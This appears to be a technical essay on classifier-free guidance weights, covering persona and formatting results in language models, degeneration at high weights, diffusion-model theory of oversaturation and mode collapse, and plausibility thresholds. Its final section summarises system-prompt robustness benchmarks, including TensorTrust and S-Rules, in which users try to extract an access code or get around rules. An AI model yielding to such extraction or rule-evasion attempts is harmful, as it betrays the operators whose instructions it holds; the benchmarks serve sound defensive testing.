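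The high best weight makes sense for this task because the chatbot often didn't follow unusual system prompts, which left a lot of room to improve, and because a strange style doesn't need to be accurate. In one published example, the model was asked to explain the Cambridge Analytica scandal enthusiastically. Its response at γ = 5 opened with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and still explained the misuse of personal data. In another, the model was asked to describe a band seductively. Its response at γ = 3 included the phrase "clouds of pure euphoria" but gave almost no information about the band.

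He and colleagues ran a smaller study, with 15 participants, in which the ratings had no peak. They asked Llama 2 7B chat about films on behalf of users who liked an unrelated genre, such as a comedy fan asking about the science fiction film *Blade Runner 2049*. Each participant rated 14 answers at each whole-number weight from 0 to 4, on a scale from 1 (not personalised) to 5 (personalised). The ratings rose with the weight (a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.67). GPT-3.5, given similar instructions, rated most answers three or four, and its ratings showed no clear rise.

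The instructions let participants ignore whether the answers were factually correct, which favoured large weights. At weights of 2 and 3, the model wrote plainly that *Blade Runner 2049* is not a comedy. At 4, it began with the odd phrase "Irony comedy movies" and described one actor's performance as campy comic relief. That answer is more personalised but describes the film less accurately. The study shows that people can see the effect of guidance up to a weight of 4, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer the result.

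### Facts, repetition and garbled text

He and colleagues checked factual accuracy separately, with multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA. They amplified contexts such as "I am a middle school teacher" and "Math is not real", and accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at γ = 4. This loss is small for such a large weight, but the test was easy. The contexts had little to do with the questions, so they probably changed the relative probabilities of the answers very little, and multiplying a small change by four still gives a small change. A model choosing from a list also cannot drift as it would in a long explanation.

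The experiments on longer text went only up to γ = 2. Llama 2 chat continued Wikipedia articles for up to 512 tokens in four formats: an encyclopedia entry, a news article, a science fiction story and a poem. A diversity score based on distinct word sequences fell slightly for the encyclopedia entry, from 0.78 to 0.76, stayed the same for news, and rose a little for the story and the poem. Similarity between the opening and the continuation fell by 0.02 to 0.03 in three of the four formats. A weight of 2 therefore did not noticeably increase repetition in texts of several hundred words, but none of these studies measured repetition at higher weights in texts of that length.

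*Context Steering* puts the upper limit of the usable range at around 5. The main text reports "numerical issues" from that weight onwards, while the appendix suggests staying between −3 and 5, though the limits depend on the case. The published failures include words run together, fragments of foreign languages and random text. At γ = 7, an answer about chip design begins with "as Mechaniast engineer yourselfoot ray happy". At γ = 6, an answer about symphonies turns into what looks like stray text from a web page, including "beatles logo transparent". Other answers recover, such as one at γ = 7.5 that describes *Blade Runner 2049* fairly normally after a confused first sentence.

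He and colleagues call these results numerically unstable in their appendix, but offer no evidence of an arithmetic fault. Rounding is a possible cause, since some software stores logits in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format that rounds values between 16 and 32 by up to 0.06. At γ = 6, the worst combination of two such errors would change a token's score by about 0.7, which at their temperature of 0.6 makes the token about three times more or less likely. That could change which of two similarly likely tokens is chosen, but it would rarely put a Russian fragment into an English sentence. The guided rule can produce such fragments even with exact arithmetic, by raising the score of a very rare token with a high ratio, so the failures look more like the degeneration described earlier than a software problem.

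### Do tuned models leave less room for guidance?

Few recent experiments compare a range of guidance weights, perhaps because guidance, as Li and colleagues note, is not widely used for language models. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* tests guidance on system prompts but also applies a rule against implausible tokens, so its results don't isolate the effect of the weight. The two most useful sets of results cover models of up to 32 billion parameters.

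Dong and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as limits on length. All five did best at γ = 2, where four gained between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points over ordinary prompting and Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5. (The article gives an average gain of 5.2 points, but the results in its table average 3.1.) At γ = 3, the same four models scored 2.7 to 5.9 points below ordinary prompting, while Llama was still 4.9 points above it.

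Results from the five models don't support their claim that models with lower initial scores benefit most, since Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest score and gained only 1.2 points, while Llama had the second-highest score. Their test of five different wordings of the system prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B supports it better. The two wordings that worked worst without guidance, at about 57% each, improved by 12 and 8 points at γ = 2, while the one that worked best, at 64%, improved by 1. With guidance, all five scored between 65% and 69%. As with Bloom's translations, guidance helped more when the prompt alone worked poorly.

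Quality fell at even lower weights in the reasoning models. Yang and colleagues guided every token at a weight of 1.5, steering away from a prompt with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added. They tested the models on competition maths problems from AIME 2024, averaging eight runs, and on six other benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and code.

| Model | AIME, γ = 1 | AIME, γ = 1.5 | Other benchmarks, γ = 1 | Other benchmarks, γ = 1.5 |
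|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2% | 48.3% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 73.3% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6% | 72.9% | 88.7% | 86.0% |

On the other benchmarks, the weakest model gained the most and the strongest was the only one to lose noticeably. Some of DeepSeek's gain may have come from guidance breaking repetitive loops. The researchers always took the top token in those tests, which made this model repeat itself badly on science questions. On AIME they sampled instead, and guidance lowered DeepSeek's score. Four of the five models did worse on AIME with guidance, although for Qwen3-8B the difference was one answer in 240.

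Reasoning models are more sensitive to guidance, probably because their working is long. If guidance added a one-in-100,000 chance per token of an error the model doesn't recover from, it would spoil 0.2% of 200-token answers but almost 10% of 10,000-token answers. These numbers are invented, and real reasoning models can often notice and correct a mistake. But Yang and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they guided Qwen3-8B only at steps where it was already fairly confident. Its AIME score fell from 73.8% to 71.7%, which suggests that interfering with sound steps causes some of the damage.

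Guidance can still help a tuned model, especially when the request goes against its training. Tuning already teaches a model to be a helpful, competent assistant, so amplifying a request for that adds little. But Qwen-2.5-14B played the weak maths student described earlier only under guidance. Dong and colleagues found that weights of 1.5 to 2 were best for formatting, and weights of 2 to 3 for behaviour that conflicts with the assistant's usual role.

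### Following the prompt and doing the task well

The same five models show that different measures peak at different weights. These are averages across the models in the results of Dong and colleagues:

| Measure | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards a persona's views (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Formatting instructions followed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Maths problems solved as a strong student | 90.2% | 87.9% | 77.7% |

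The persona score measures how far one statement about a persona moves the model's answers to questions about its personality, politics and ethics. It was still rising at a weight of 3 in all five models. On average, formatting was best at a weight of 2 and maths was best with no guidance, even though the prompt specified a student who is good at maths. Someone who chose the weight by persona score alone would pick at least 3 and lose 12 percentage points in maths.

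None of these measures directly tests how well the text reads. Dong and colleagues suggest that formatting gets worse at a weight of 3 because the text becomes less coherent, but they did not measure coherence. Zhou and colleagues found that large weights in their text diffusion model reduced success on most tasks and made the text less fluent.

The weight at which quality peaks can also depend on the contrast prompt. In the test of domain limits described earlier, Dong and colleagues used a single score for how well a model accepted suitable questions and refused others. With the default assistant prompt as the contrast, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 51.8 to 45.4 at γ = 2 and 37.5 at γ = 3. With an explicit description of the unwanted behaviour as the contrast, its score stayed within about a point of 52 up to γ = 4. The explicit contrast carried less risk of a drop in score but often produced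 smaller gains. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B reached 66.4 at γ = 3 with the default contrast and only 56.8 at γ = 4 with the explicit one.

Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a weight between 1.5 and 2 and raising it only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt. That advice suits personas and formatting, but even 1.5 was too high for long mathematical reasoning in most of the models Yang and colleagues tested.

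## What do oversaturated images explain about text?

Researchers have studied large guidance weights for longer, and more mathematically, in image models than in language models. Heavily guided images become oversaturated, look alike and eventually become incoherent, much as guided text becomes exaggerated and degenerates. Part of the explanation also applies to text, but the rest depends on images being made of continuous quantities, such as brightness, rather than separate tokens.

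### Following the score

A diffusion model learns from real images mixed with random noise, in amounts from slight to overwhelming. For each noise level, it estimates the score, the direction of change that would raise the noisy image's log probability fastest. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps along the score as the noise level falls. Some samplers add fresh noise at each step, but most of the theory below concerns deterministic ones, where the starting noise fixes the final image. Guidance combines the two prompts' scores by the same rule as in text, but each step shifts the image by a continuous amount instead of choosing a token.

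### Colour, size and variety

At every step, the score implies a prediction of the finished image, and guidance extrapolates that prediction. Suppose a pixel's redness runs from 0 to 1, and the model predicts 0.6 with the prompt "a sunset" and 0.4 without it. At γ = 6, the guided prediction is 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is well above the maximum. If later steps don't bring the value back into range, the software clips it to 1 and the pixel comes out fully red.

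Most recent image models work on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the latents of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 100 prompts. As the guidance weight rose, the norm of the latent (its length as a vector) grew, and images whose latents had larger norms had more saturated colours. This is only a correlation, but a method that limits the growth also reduced the colour distortion, which makes a causal link more likely.

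They also proved a related result for a simple model in which each class of image is a round cloud of points. If a class lies on the outside of the collection, guidance always moves its samples further outwards than ordinary sampling from the same starting noise does. The theorem is about movement in one outward direction, not length itself, and it doesn't cover a class surrounded by others. But it explains why extrapolation tends to produce extreme values, since a class with an unusual trait is likely to be on the outside.

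As the guidance weight rises, images lose variety before their colours become garish. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* describes a pattern that researchers have known since the method's early days. A score that compares a whole set of generated images with real ones is best at small weights, while one that mostly reflects the quality of individual images keeps improving as the weight rises.

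Video models show the same colour problem. In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) raised the weight in the model Mochi. This repaired 54% of failures on rare combinations such as a snowy beach, but it also saturated the colours. They attribute the saturation to the larger weight amplifying every attribute of the prompt at once. The Llama 2 answer about a police officer had a similar cause.

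Their results for negation also have a parallel in text. For prompts such as "a highway at sunset with no vehicles", a larger weight repaired 17% of failures, while generating again repaired 25%. They suggest that mentioning vehicles pushes the model towards showing them, even after "no", and that a larger weight strengthens this effect. OPT-6.7B seemed to react similarly to the phrase "does not exhibit gender stereotypes". The measurements behind their explanation are fairly weak, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29, and a larger weight helped under different conditions in a second video model.

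### Samples at the far edge of a class

Chidambaram and colleagues found that guidance fails to sample from the tilted distribution because tilting before adding noise gives a different result from tilting afterward. For example, suppose some feature of an image averages zero under both prompts, with a variance of 1 under the target prompt and 4 under the contrast prompt. Tilting at γ = 3 gives a variance of 1 / (3/1 − 2/4) = 0.4, and adding noise with a variance of 4 raises it to 4.4. Adding the noise first raises the two variances to 5 and 8, and tilting then gives 1 / (3/5 − 2/8), or about 2.9.

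Sampling from the tilted distribution requires the score for the variance of 4.4. Guidance gives the score for a variance of 2.9, which pulls the feature towards zero about one and a half times as strongly. The two scores agree only when no noise is left, and by then the sampler has taken nearly all its steps.

The best illustration by Chidambaram and colleagues has two classes that never overlap. They can be pictured as two squares of points, one on the left and one on the right, with guidance towards the right-hand one. A perfect classifier is equally certain about every point in that square, so the tilted distribution is the same at any positive weight. Yet guided samples gather along the square's right-hand edge, as far as possible from the other class.

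The cause lies in the noisy stages, when the two classes overlap and a classifier would be unsure. Guidance pushes a sample that starts nearer the wrong class with up to about 2γ − 1 times the normal strength, and one halfway between the classes with about γ times. At γ = 4, these are seven and four times. The sample overshoots the right-hand square. As the noise fades, ordinary denoising pulls it back, but the process is almost over when it reaches the square's nearest edge, so it stays there.

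Chidambaram and colleagues call these extreme points "archetypes". Their theorem guarantees the effect only for very large weights, and they did not try to find the smallest sufficient weight. With their constants, the theorem requires a weight with more than 4,000 digits. The evidence for ordinary weights therefore comes from experiments. In a simulation with the two squares, samples at γ = 4 were tightly concentrated and still mostly inside the correct square, but more of them landed outside it at higher weights. Samples from a model trained on handwritten digits also looked best at γ = 4, and above that they overshot and swung back, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the researchers saw no such swing even at γ = 25, probably because real categories overlap.

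Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found something similar in one dimension. Guidance bent the samples' paths away from the point where a classifier would be undecided, and the bending was already strong at γ = 2.5. In a test of classifier guidance, they changed the classifier but kept the starting noise and the unguided model the same. The paths changed completely, and a fair number of samples ended up in the wrong class at γ = 1 with the cruder of the two classifiers.

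### Leaving the data altogether

The edge effect occurs even with perfect scores. In a separate theorem about imperfect scores, Chidambaram and colleagues show that however small a model's average error is, there are cases where a large enough guidance weight sends nearly every sample outside the range of the real data.

The construction uses the overshoot. Training measures errors on noisy versions of real images, so errors in regions where such images almost never fall hardly affect the average. Ordinary sampling rarely enters those regions either, but heavy guidance sends samples through them, and a wrong score there can stop a sample from coming back. The result would hold even on a computer with unlimited precision. Because the construction is a worst case, it shows that a low average error can't guarantee safety at large weights, but it doesn't show that every imperfect model fails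 in this way.

On ImageNet, Chidambaram and colleagues measured how far generated pixel values fell outside the valid range. The values stayed within the range up to a guidance weight of γ = 5, which also gave the best-looking images. Larger weights produced invalid values and visible oddities. They describe this as a minimal demonstration, but it connects the theorem to something people can see, because a pixel beyond the valid range appears fully saturated.

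### The reply from high dimensions

The proofs about edges concern one dimension, but images have thousands. In *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue that the distortion fades as dimensions are added. They study two round classes whose centres move further apart as the number of dimensions, d, grows.

In this setting, each class pulls the image toward it, and this pull strengthens rapidly with the dimension d. Early in sampling, before the image has settled into a class, guidance speeds up its approach to the right one. The pull of that class then brings the guided path back to the path of ordinary sampling. After that, the scores with and without the prompt are nearly the same, so guidance has almost nothing to amplify. The remaining overshoot, relative to the class's distance from the centre, is on the order of 1/√d, so going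 from 5 dimensions to 200 should shrink it by a factor of about six.

Their simulations are consistent with this. With 5 dimensions, guided samples overshot the centre of the class, and their spread fell from 1.00 at γ = 1 to 0.85 at γ = 2.5 and 0.83 at γ = 21. With 200 dimensions, the spread was 1.00 at all three weights.

Pavasovic and colleagues use "correct" distribution to mean the one that ordinary prompting gives, not the tilted one. In their limit, changing the weight would make almost no difference to the results. It plainly makes a difference in real image models with thousands of dimensions, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. The assumption of exact scores may fail, and they suspect that imperfect scores account for the practical benefits of guidance. The assumption that classes are widely separated may also fail, since it suits "cat" and "aeroplane" better than "a red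 car" and "a car".

The theory still gets some of the timing right. In both its simulations and measurements of real image models, the gap between the two scores rose and then fell during sampling, so guidance had the largest gap to amplify in the middle.

### Magnified features and a favoured image

*Understanding Mode Collapse* makes different assumptions about the two predictions. Because images generated without a prompt look poor, it treats them as one featureless cloud, and it treats the images for a prompt as several distinct clusters around that cloud. Under these assumptions, the guided distribution has an exact formula with two parts. One part multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by γ. The other gives more weight to images near the one that the model would generate from a starting noise of zero.

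In the simplest case, the prompt gives two peaks, at −3 and 3, and the cloud is centred on 0. At γ = 3, magnification alone would move the peaks to −9 and 9. The second part of the formula moves them slightly back toward 0, to just over 8 on each side. The features end up at nearly three times their normal strength, which is roughly how a caricature exaggerates them.

The researchers checked both parts on large image models. Raising the weight pushed images along the directions that separated each cluster from the unprompted average, but not along random directions. They also chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. With 512 starting noises for each prompt, the share matching the favoured version grew with the weight, but some variety remained even at large weights, as the formula predicts. They had to approximate the favoured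 image because a starting noise of exactly zero often produced badly flawed pictures.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, make fewer assumptions about the data. They derive a formula for any deterministic guided sampler with exact scores:

guided density ∝ tilted density × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) × accumulated squared gap)

The gap is the difference between the two scores, added up along the path that led to the image, with more weight on steps where the noise changes quickly. It disappears at γ = 0 and γ = 1. At higher weights, the sampler produces fewer images than the tilted distribution would when their paths pass through regions where the two scores differ greatly. In a small test problem, the samples closely matched the formula.

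### The edge effect in a two-word text

The edge effect has no counterpart for a single token. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* proved that when a model that generates text by filling in blanks has only one blank to fill, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. If two classes share no tokens, guidance has no effect at any weight. The two squares had the same set-up but the opposite result, because tokens aren't arranged in space and so none of them is at an edge.

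If the classes do share tokens, guidance takes probability away from the shared ones. Suppose texts about cats and dogs are equally common. In a text about a cat, the next word is "purr" 60% of the time, "meow" 10% and "pet" 30%. "Pet" is just as likely in a text about a dog. With an empty contrast prompt that reflects both kinds of text, guidance at γ = 3 lowers "pet" from 30% to about 10%. "Purr" stays six times as likely as "meow" because both words appear only in texts about cats. A contrast prompt describing an opposite persona removes this restraint, as it did for "WOWZA".

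Something like the edge effect returns with the second token. Suppose half of all texts are "The dog", a quarter are "The cat" and a quarter are "My cat". The target prompt asks for a cat, and the contrast prompt is empty.

| Text | Target prompt (γ = 1) | Tilted distribution (γ = 3) | Token-by-token guidance (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat" | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| "My cat" | 50% | 50% | 90% |
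| "The dog" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both cat texts are certain to be about a cat, so the tilted distribution gives them equal probability. Token-by-token guidance favours "My" because no dog text begins with it. It therefore favours the text that has least in common with the other class, just as the image sampler favoured the far edge of the square. In both cases the bias arises partway through generation, while the class is still uncertain.

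This suggests that the persona should be apparent early in guided text. The Llama 2 answers that open with "WOWZA!" fit that prediction, but the high ratio of "WOWZA" alone would produce the same opening. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other.

The formula from Jiang and Ma also has a version for text. Token-by-token guidance divides each text's tilted probability by the normalisers computed at each token. When the two prompts give only slightly different probabilities for the next token, the logarithm of each normaliser is roughly ½ γ(γ − 1) times the variance of the log ratio, the same factor as in the image formula. The correspondence is only partial, because an image sampler revises the whole picture at every step and can drift away and return, while a language model writing from left to right can't revise a token it has already written.

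### Errors, size and collapse

Error amplification carries over to text most directly. The guided rule multiplies differences between estimates in both kinds of model, and neither kind learns much about cases that are rare in its training data. These cases are strange half-finished images for an image model, and very unlikely tokens and the odd partial texts that result from choosing them for a language model. The off-support theorem doesn't apply to text, but the weakness behind it does. A model can have a low average error on ordinary writing and still give poor estimates for the text that heavy guidance leads it to produce.

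Zhao and Schwing's experiment with two classifiers also has a counterpart in text, since changing the contrast prompt changes the implicit classifier. This may explain why Dong and colleagues found that one contrast prompt damaged a model's behaviour at γ = 2 while another was harmless up to γ = 4.

The growth in colour and norm has no direct equivalent in text. In an image model, an extrapolated value becomes part of the input to the next step, so it can keep growing. A language model's guided scores also spread out as the weight increases, but each step ends in the choice of one token, which the model reads the same way whether its score was slightly or far above the others. Guidance also cannot produce a word more enthusiastic than the most enthusiastic one in the vocabulary. Methods that limit the growth of latents therefore have nothing equivalent to act on in ordinary language models,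 although they might in the less common kind that denoises numerical vectors.

The loss of variety looks similar in images and text but can go further in text. In the image model with clusters, some variety survives at any weight, whereas at a single step of text generation, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio of target to contrast probability as the weight grows. The clusters model also assumes that the contrast is much cruder than the target, which may suit an empty prompt but is a poor fit for two equally detailed personas.

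The argument from high dimensions is hard to apply to text. A large vocabulary does not amount to many dimensions, since only one token fills each position. The closest equivalent to a class's influence on an image is probably the text already written, which can bring the two prompts' predictions closer together. If this worked as well as it does in the theory of Pavasovic and colleagues, guidance would be harmless once the text had established the persona.

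### Language models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion language models offer a way to check this. Like ordinary language models, they generate tokens, but they start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys guided one of them, LLaDA, at γ = 3 on 13 kinds of task, such as using given keywords or expressing a given sentiment, with 200 prompts for each. For every prompt, they looked for the earliest point at which they could return to ordinary prompting without making the finished text less likely to meet the requirement.

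When guidance helped, it usually did so early. At the typical switching point, 70% of the positions were still blank in the keyword tasks, 78% in the length task and 55% in the sentiment task. On all 13 kinds of task, switching at the point chosen for each prompt was no worse than full guidance, within a preset margin of three percentage points. The timing resembles that in image models, where guidance matters most before the image has settled into its class.

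Late guidance was not harmless, however. On new texts for 905 prompts, it made almost no difference to success and a large difference to fluency:

| | Requirement met | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance throughout | 83% | 123 |
| Guidance, then ordinary prompting | 82% | 85 |

In the sentiment task, stopping guidance early even raised success from 66.6% to 70.8%. Guidance therefore kept changing the choice of tokens after it had stopped being useful, whereas in the high-dimensional theory its effect would have faded. These late steps may account for part of LLaDA's perplexity in the earlier series of weights, though Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys made this comparison at only one weight.

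They also derived a condition for guidance to help at a given step. When the weight increases slightly, the expected chance of success changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the log ratio and each option's chance of leading to success. Guidance therefore helps only when the tokens it favours are also the ones more likely to lead to a good result. This was true at few steps, mostly early ones. The condition also makes precise what probably went wrong with "no vehicles", where guidance amplified a direction that led away from success. Every kind of task included some prompts that succeeded only with guidance and others that guidance spoiled.

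LLaDA normally can't change a token after filling it in, so a bad choice is as permanent as it is in left-to-right generation. When the researchers reopened a few filled positions in failed texts and let guided generation continue, 15 to 18 percentage points more of them met the requirement, and perplexity usually fell too. The researchers didn't test whether guidance had caused the original mistakes, but the result supports the idea that permanent tokens make text more fragile than images, which a sampler can revise until the last step.

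### Images written token by token

The other intermediate case is an image model that works like an ordinary language model. It divides a picture into small patches, represents each patch by a token from a fixed list, and writes the tokens one after another. Zhou, Pan and colleagues point out that explanations based on the diffusion process don't apply directly to such models, which don't generate images by removing noise.

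The researchers took three of these models and always chose the highest-scoring token. With the prompt alone (γ = 1), the pictures were almost a single flat colour. When they used only the difference between the two predictions, which guidance approaches as the weight grows, the pictures had far too much texture and detail. A normal guidance weight gave sensible pictures between these extremes. Three measures of texture, averaged over 500 images, mostly followed the same order.

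The flat colour is a form of repetition. With or without the prompt, the model's most likely next token is usually a copy of earlier ones. Real pictures contain large plain areas, such as sky, where copying is correct, and the researchers proved for a simplified model that even successful training produces this tendency. The prompt adds texture, but its effect is too weak to overcome the copying on its own.

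Guidance corrects repeated patches of flat colour by the same arithmetic that made "WOWZA" overtake "good". Suppose a repeated patch has a 60% chance under both prompts, while a patch with the right texture has a 5% chance under the target prompt and 1% under the contrast. The texture patch becomes more likely than the repeated one at a weight of about 2.5. Above that, guidance breaks up the flat colour. At much larger weights it leaves only texture, much as choosing words only by the ratio of their probabilities under the two prompts would fill a sentence with mentions of dragons.

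Guidance therefore removes repetition in these image models, but in text it can sustain a loop when the repeated words are markers of the target prompt. This is because both predictions in the image models tend to repeat, so subtracting one from the other cancels the repetition. The two predictions for ordinary text mostly share grammar and subject matter, which a reader wants to keep.

This may be one reason image generators commonly use larger weights than suit most text prompts. An image model of this kind needs a fairly large weight just to stop copying the last patch. A language model that already writes varied sentences does not have this fault, so the same weight only exaggerates its output.

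## Does barring implausible tokens prevent the damage?

Text at large guidance weights often goes wrong because of a token that is very unlikely under the target prompt, such as "smile" as the first word of an answer. A simple remedy is to bar such tokens before applying guidance. This removes most of the nonsense but reduces exaggeration much less, because many of the words that mark a trait are plausible under the target prompt.

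### The plausibility threshold

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced the rule in *Contrastive Decoding*, alongside the expert-and-amateur method described earlier. Adapted to two prompts, the rule keeps a token only if

P(token | c) ≥ α × (probability of the most likely token under c)

and gives every other token a probability of zero. With α = 0.1, the cutoff is 6% when the most likely token has a 60% chance, and 0.5% when it has a 5% chance.

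Their method needed a rule like this because it ranked tokens by log ratio alone, which can favour very unlikely tokens and penalise obvious ones. In one example, the right continuation was "1961", which the expert gave a probability of 0.1. The expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of only three in a billion, but the amateur's estimate was even lower, so "NetMessage" had the highest ratio, about 37,500. In another example, "unicorn" is split into the tokens "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%. The log ratio of "orn" is therefore close to zero, below those of many bad continuations.

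The threshold fixes both. "NetMessage" falls far below the cutoff, and after "unic" the cutoff is a tenth of 99%, which no token except "orn" can reach. In general, only the most likely token remains once its probability exceeds 1 / (1 + α), which is 91% for α = 0.1. Guidance has no effect at such steps, whatever its weight, so the threshold would also preserve "Dame" after "Notre".

Li and colleagues tested the rule by removing it. They used GPT-2 XL as the expert and the smallest GPT-2 as the amateur, and generated continuations of 256 tokens each.

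| Measure | With threshold | Without threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human text (0 to 1) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Coherence with the opening | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity | 17.8 | about 200,000 |
| Diversity of word sequences (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The diversity score is perfect only because the gibberish never repeated itself. The test is also more extreme than ordinary guidance because it chooses tokens by the ratio alone, which guidance comes close to doing only at very large weights. At a weight of 2, a threshold has much less damage to prevent.

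### Exaggeration among plausible tokens

In the four-token example, a threshold of 0.1 under the enthusiastic prompt bars "WOWZA", whose 1% chance is below the 6% cutoff. Guidance then divides the probability among the rest:

| Token | Ordinary prompting | Threshold, γ = 1 | Threshold, γ = 2 | Threshold, γ = 3 | Threshold, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 60% | 61% | 39% | 18% | 2% |
| "delighted" | 30% | 30% | 59% | 82% | 98% |
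| "WOWZA" | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| other | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

At γ = 3, "delighted" has an 82% chance, compared with 30% under ordinary prompting. Any single use of "delighted" would look normal, but a speaker who nearly always chose it over "good" would still sound exaggerated. The average log ratio is 0.27 with ordinary prompting, 0.89 at γ = 3 with the threshold and 4.49 at γ = 3 without it. The threshold removes most of the increase here, but the earlier proof also applies to the shorter list of tokens, so the average can't fall as the weight rises.

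The threshold also puts no direct limit on the ratio, because it tests only how likely a token is under the target prompt. If "WOWZA" had a 7% chance there and the same ratio of 100, it would pass the threshold and receive more than 99% of the probability at γ = 3. Even a 1% chance would be enough to pass at a step where the most likely word had only 5%. The threshold therefore gives the least protection at openings and other places with many possible continuations.

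Similarly, the threshold prevents overshoot past neutrality only when it bars the word that guidance favors. In the film review, "terrible" and "wonderful" are both plausible under the plain prompt, so the threshold bars neither, and guidance at γ = 3 still reduces "terrible" from 62% to 8%. In the flood report, "wonderful" is only 0.08 times as likely as "terrible", so a threshold of 0.1 removes it and leaves "terrible" at 100%. This prevents overshoot, but it would also block any correction if the plain model's strong lean were a bias the user wanted to remove.

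The threshold is more useful against errors in the model's predictions, because a badly overrated token is less likely to turn up among fewer candidates. With the independent errors assumed earlier (σ = 0.5), the most overrated of 50,257 tokens gained a factor of about 2,000 at γ = 3. Among ten surviving tokens, the most overrated would typically gain a factor of about 16. That could still change which plausible word ranks highest, but it would rarely put a word fragment in the middle of a sentence.

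### Where to make the cut

The same cutoff can have opposite effects before guidance, when it applies to the target prompt's probabilities, and after guidance, when it applies to probabilities the weight has already distorted. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These are the results for the four-token example at γ = 3.

| Cut | "good" | "delighted" | "WOWZA" |
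|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 2.6% | 97% |
| α = 0.1, before guidance | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Top-p of 0.9, before guidance | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| α = 0.1, after guidance | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Top-p of 0.9, after guidance | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the cut comes after guidance, "WOWZA" is already the most likely token and every other word looks implausible beside it. The order also changes the list of candidates in real models. Sanchez and colleagues found that the top-p lists with and without guidance shared only about half their tokens.

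*Turning Up the Heat*, a 2024 paper on min-p sampling, uses a cutoff of the same form as the plausibility threshold, a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. Min-p is therefore the same rule when applied to the target prompt before guidance. Top-p behaves differently when many words are possible. Suppose the 9% for "other" is spread over hundreds of rare words. "WOWZA" is then the third most likely token. A top-p of 0.95 would keep it, and guidance at γ = 3 would then return it to 97%. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) points out that top-p can let in very unlikely tokens when the distribution is flat. It also criticises min-p for depending only on the top token, since two distributions with the same top probability can differ greatly in the rest.

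*Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes both top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. A temperature of T raises the ratio of each token's probability to the top token's to the power 1/T, so a min-p cutoff of 0.1 applied after temperature is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.1^T applied before it. At T = 2 that is 0.01, which would allow "WOWZA" again. Choosing the candidate tokens before changing the temperature avoids this.

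The contrast prompt is usually a poor choice for setting the threshold. A threshold based on it would limit the ratio, because a token with at least a 6% chance under the contrast prompt can't have a ratio above 17. But it would also bar words that the target prompt specifically calls for. One of the prompts collected by the system-prompt researchers has the model play Carlos the Duck and reply only with quacks and actions. "Quack" is an excellent first word for Carlos but very unlikely without that prompt, so a threshold based on the contrast prompt would keep the model from playing the part.

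### Guidance with a threshold on system prompts

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed tests of guidance combined with a threshold, using α = 0.1 and weights from 1 to 2. The target prompt was a conversation with its system prompt, and the contrast prompt usually left the system prompt out. Their printed formula for the threshold doesn't condition on either prompt, but their explanation makes clear that they meant it to condition on the target prompt. They acknowledge that the threshold departs from the Bayesian interpretation of guidance.

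They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a version that they had trained further. The extra training used examples of good responses to realistic system prompts, then pairs of better and worse responses (preference tuning). The five benchmarks measure different ways of keeping to a system prompt:

- **Handwritten:** 239 requests that either fit the system prompt or conflict with it.
- **Distractors:** 504 conversations padded with examples of unrelated tasks.
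- **S-Rules:** games and security tasks with rules that users try to get around.
- **TensorTrust:** attempts to extract an access code or gain access without it, plus legitimate uses of the code.
- **S-IFEval:** instructions that software can check, placed in the system prompt.

The scores are percentages of tests passed. S-Rules has two scores at each weight, presumably because Mu and colleagues also tried a contrast that removed only the detailed rules.

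| Model and benchmark | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 | γ = 1.4 | γ = 1.6 | γ = 1.8 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct: Handwritten | 51.9 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Instruct: Distractors | 63.3 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| Instruct: S-Rules | 62.3 / 62.3 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 62.5 / 63.6 | 61.0 / 64.0 | 61.0 / 62.8 | 60.7 / 63.3 |
| Instruct: TensorTrust | 55.4 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
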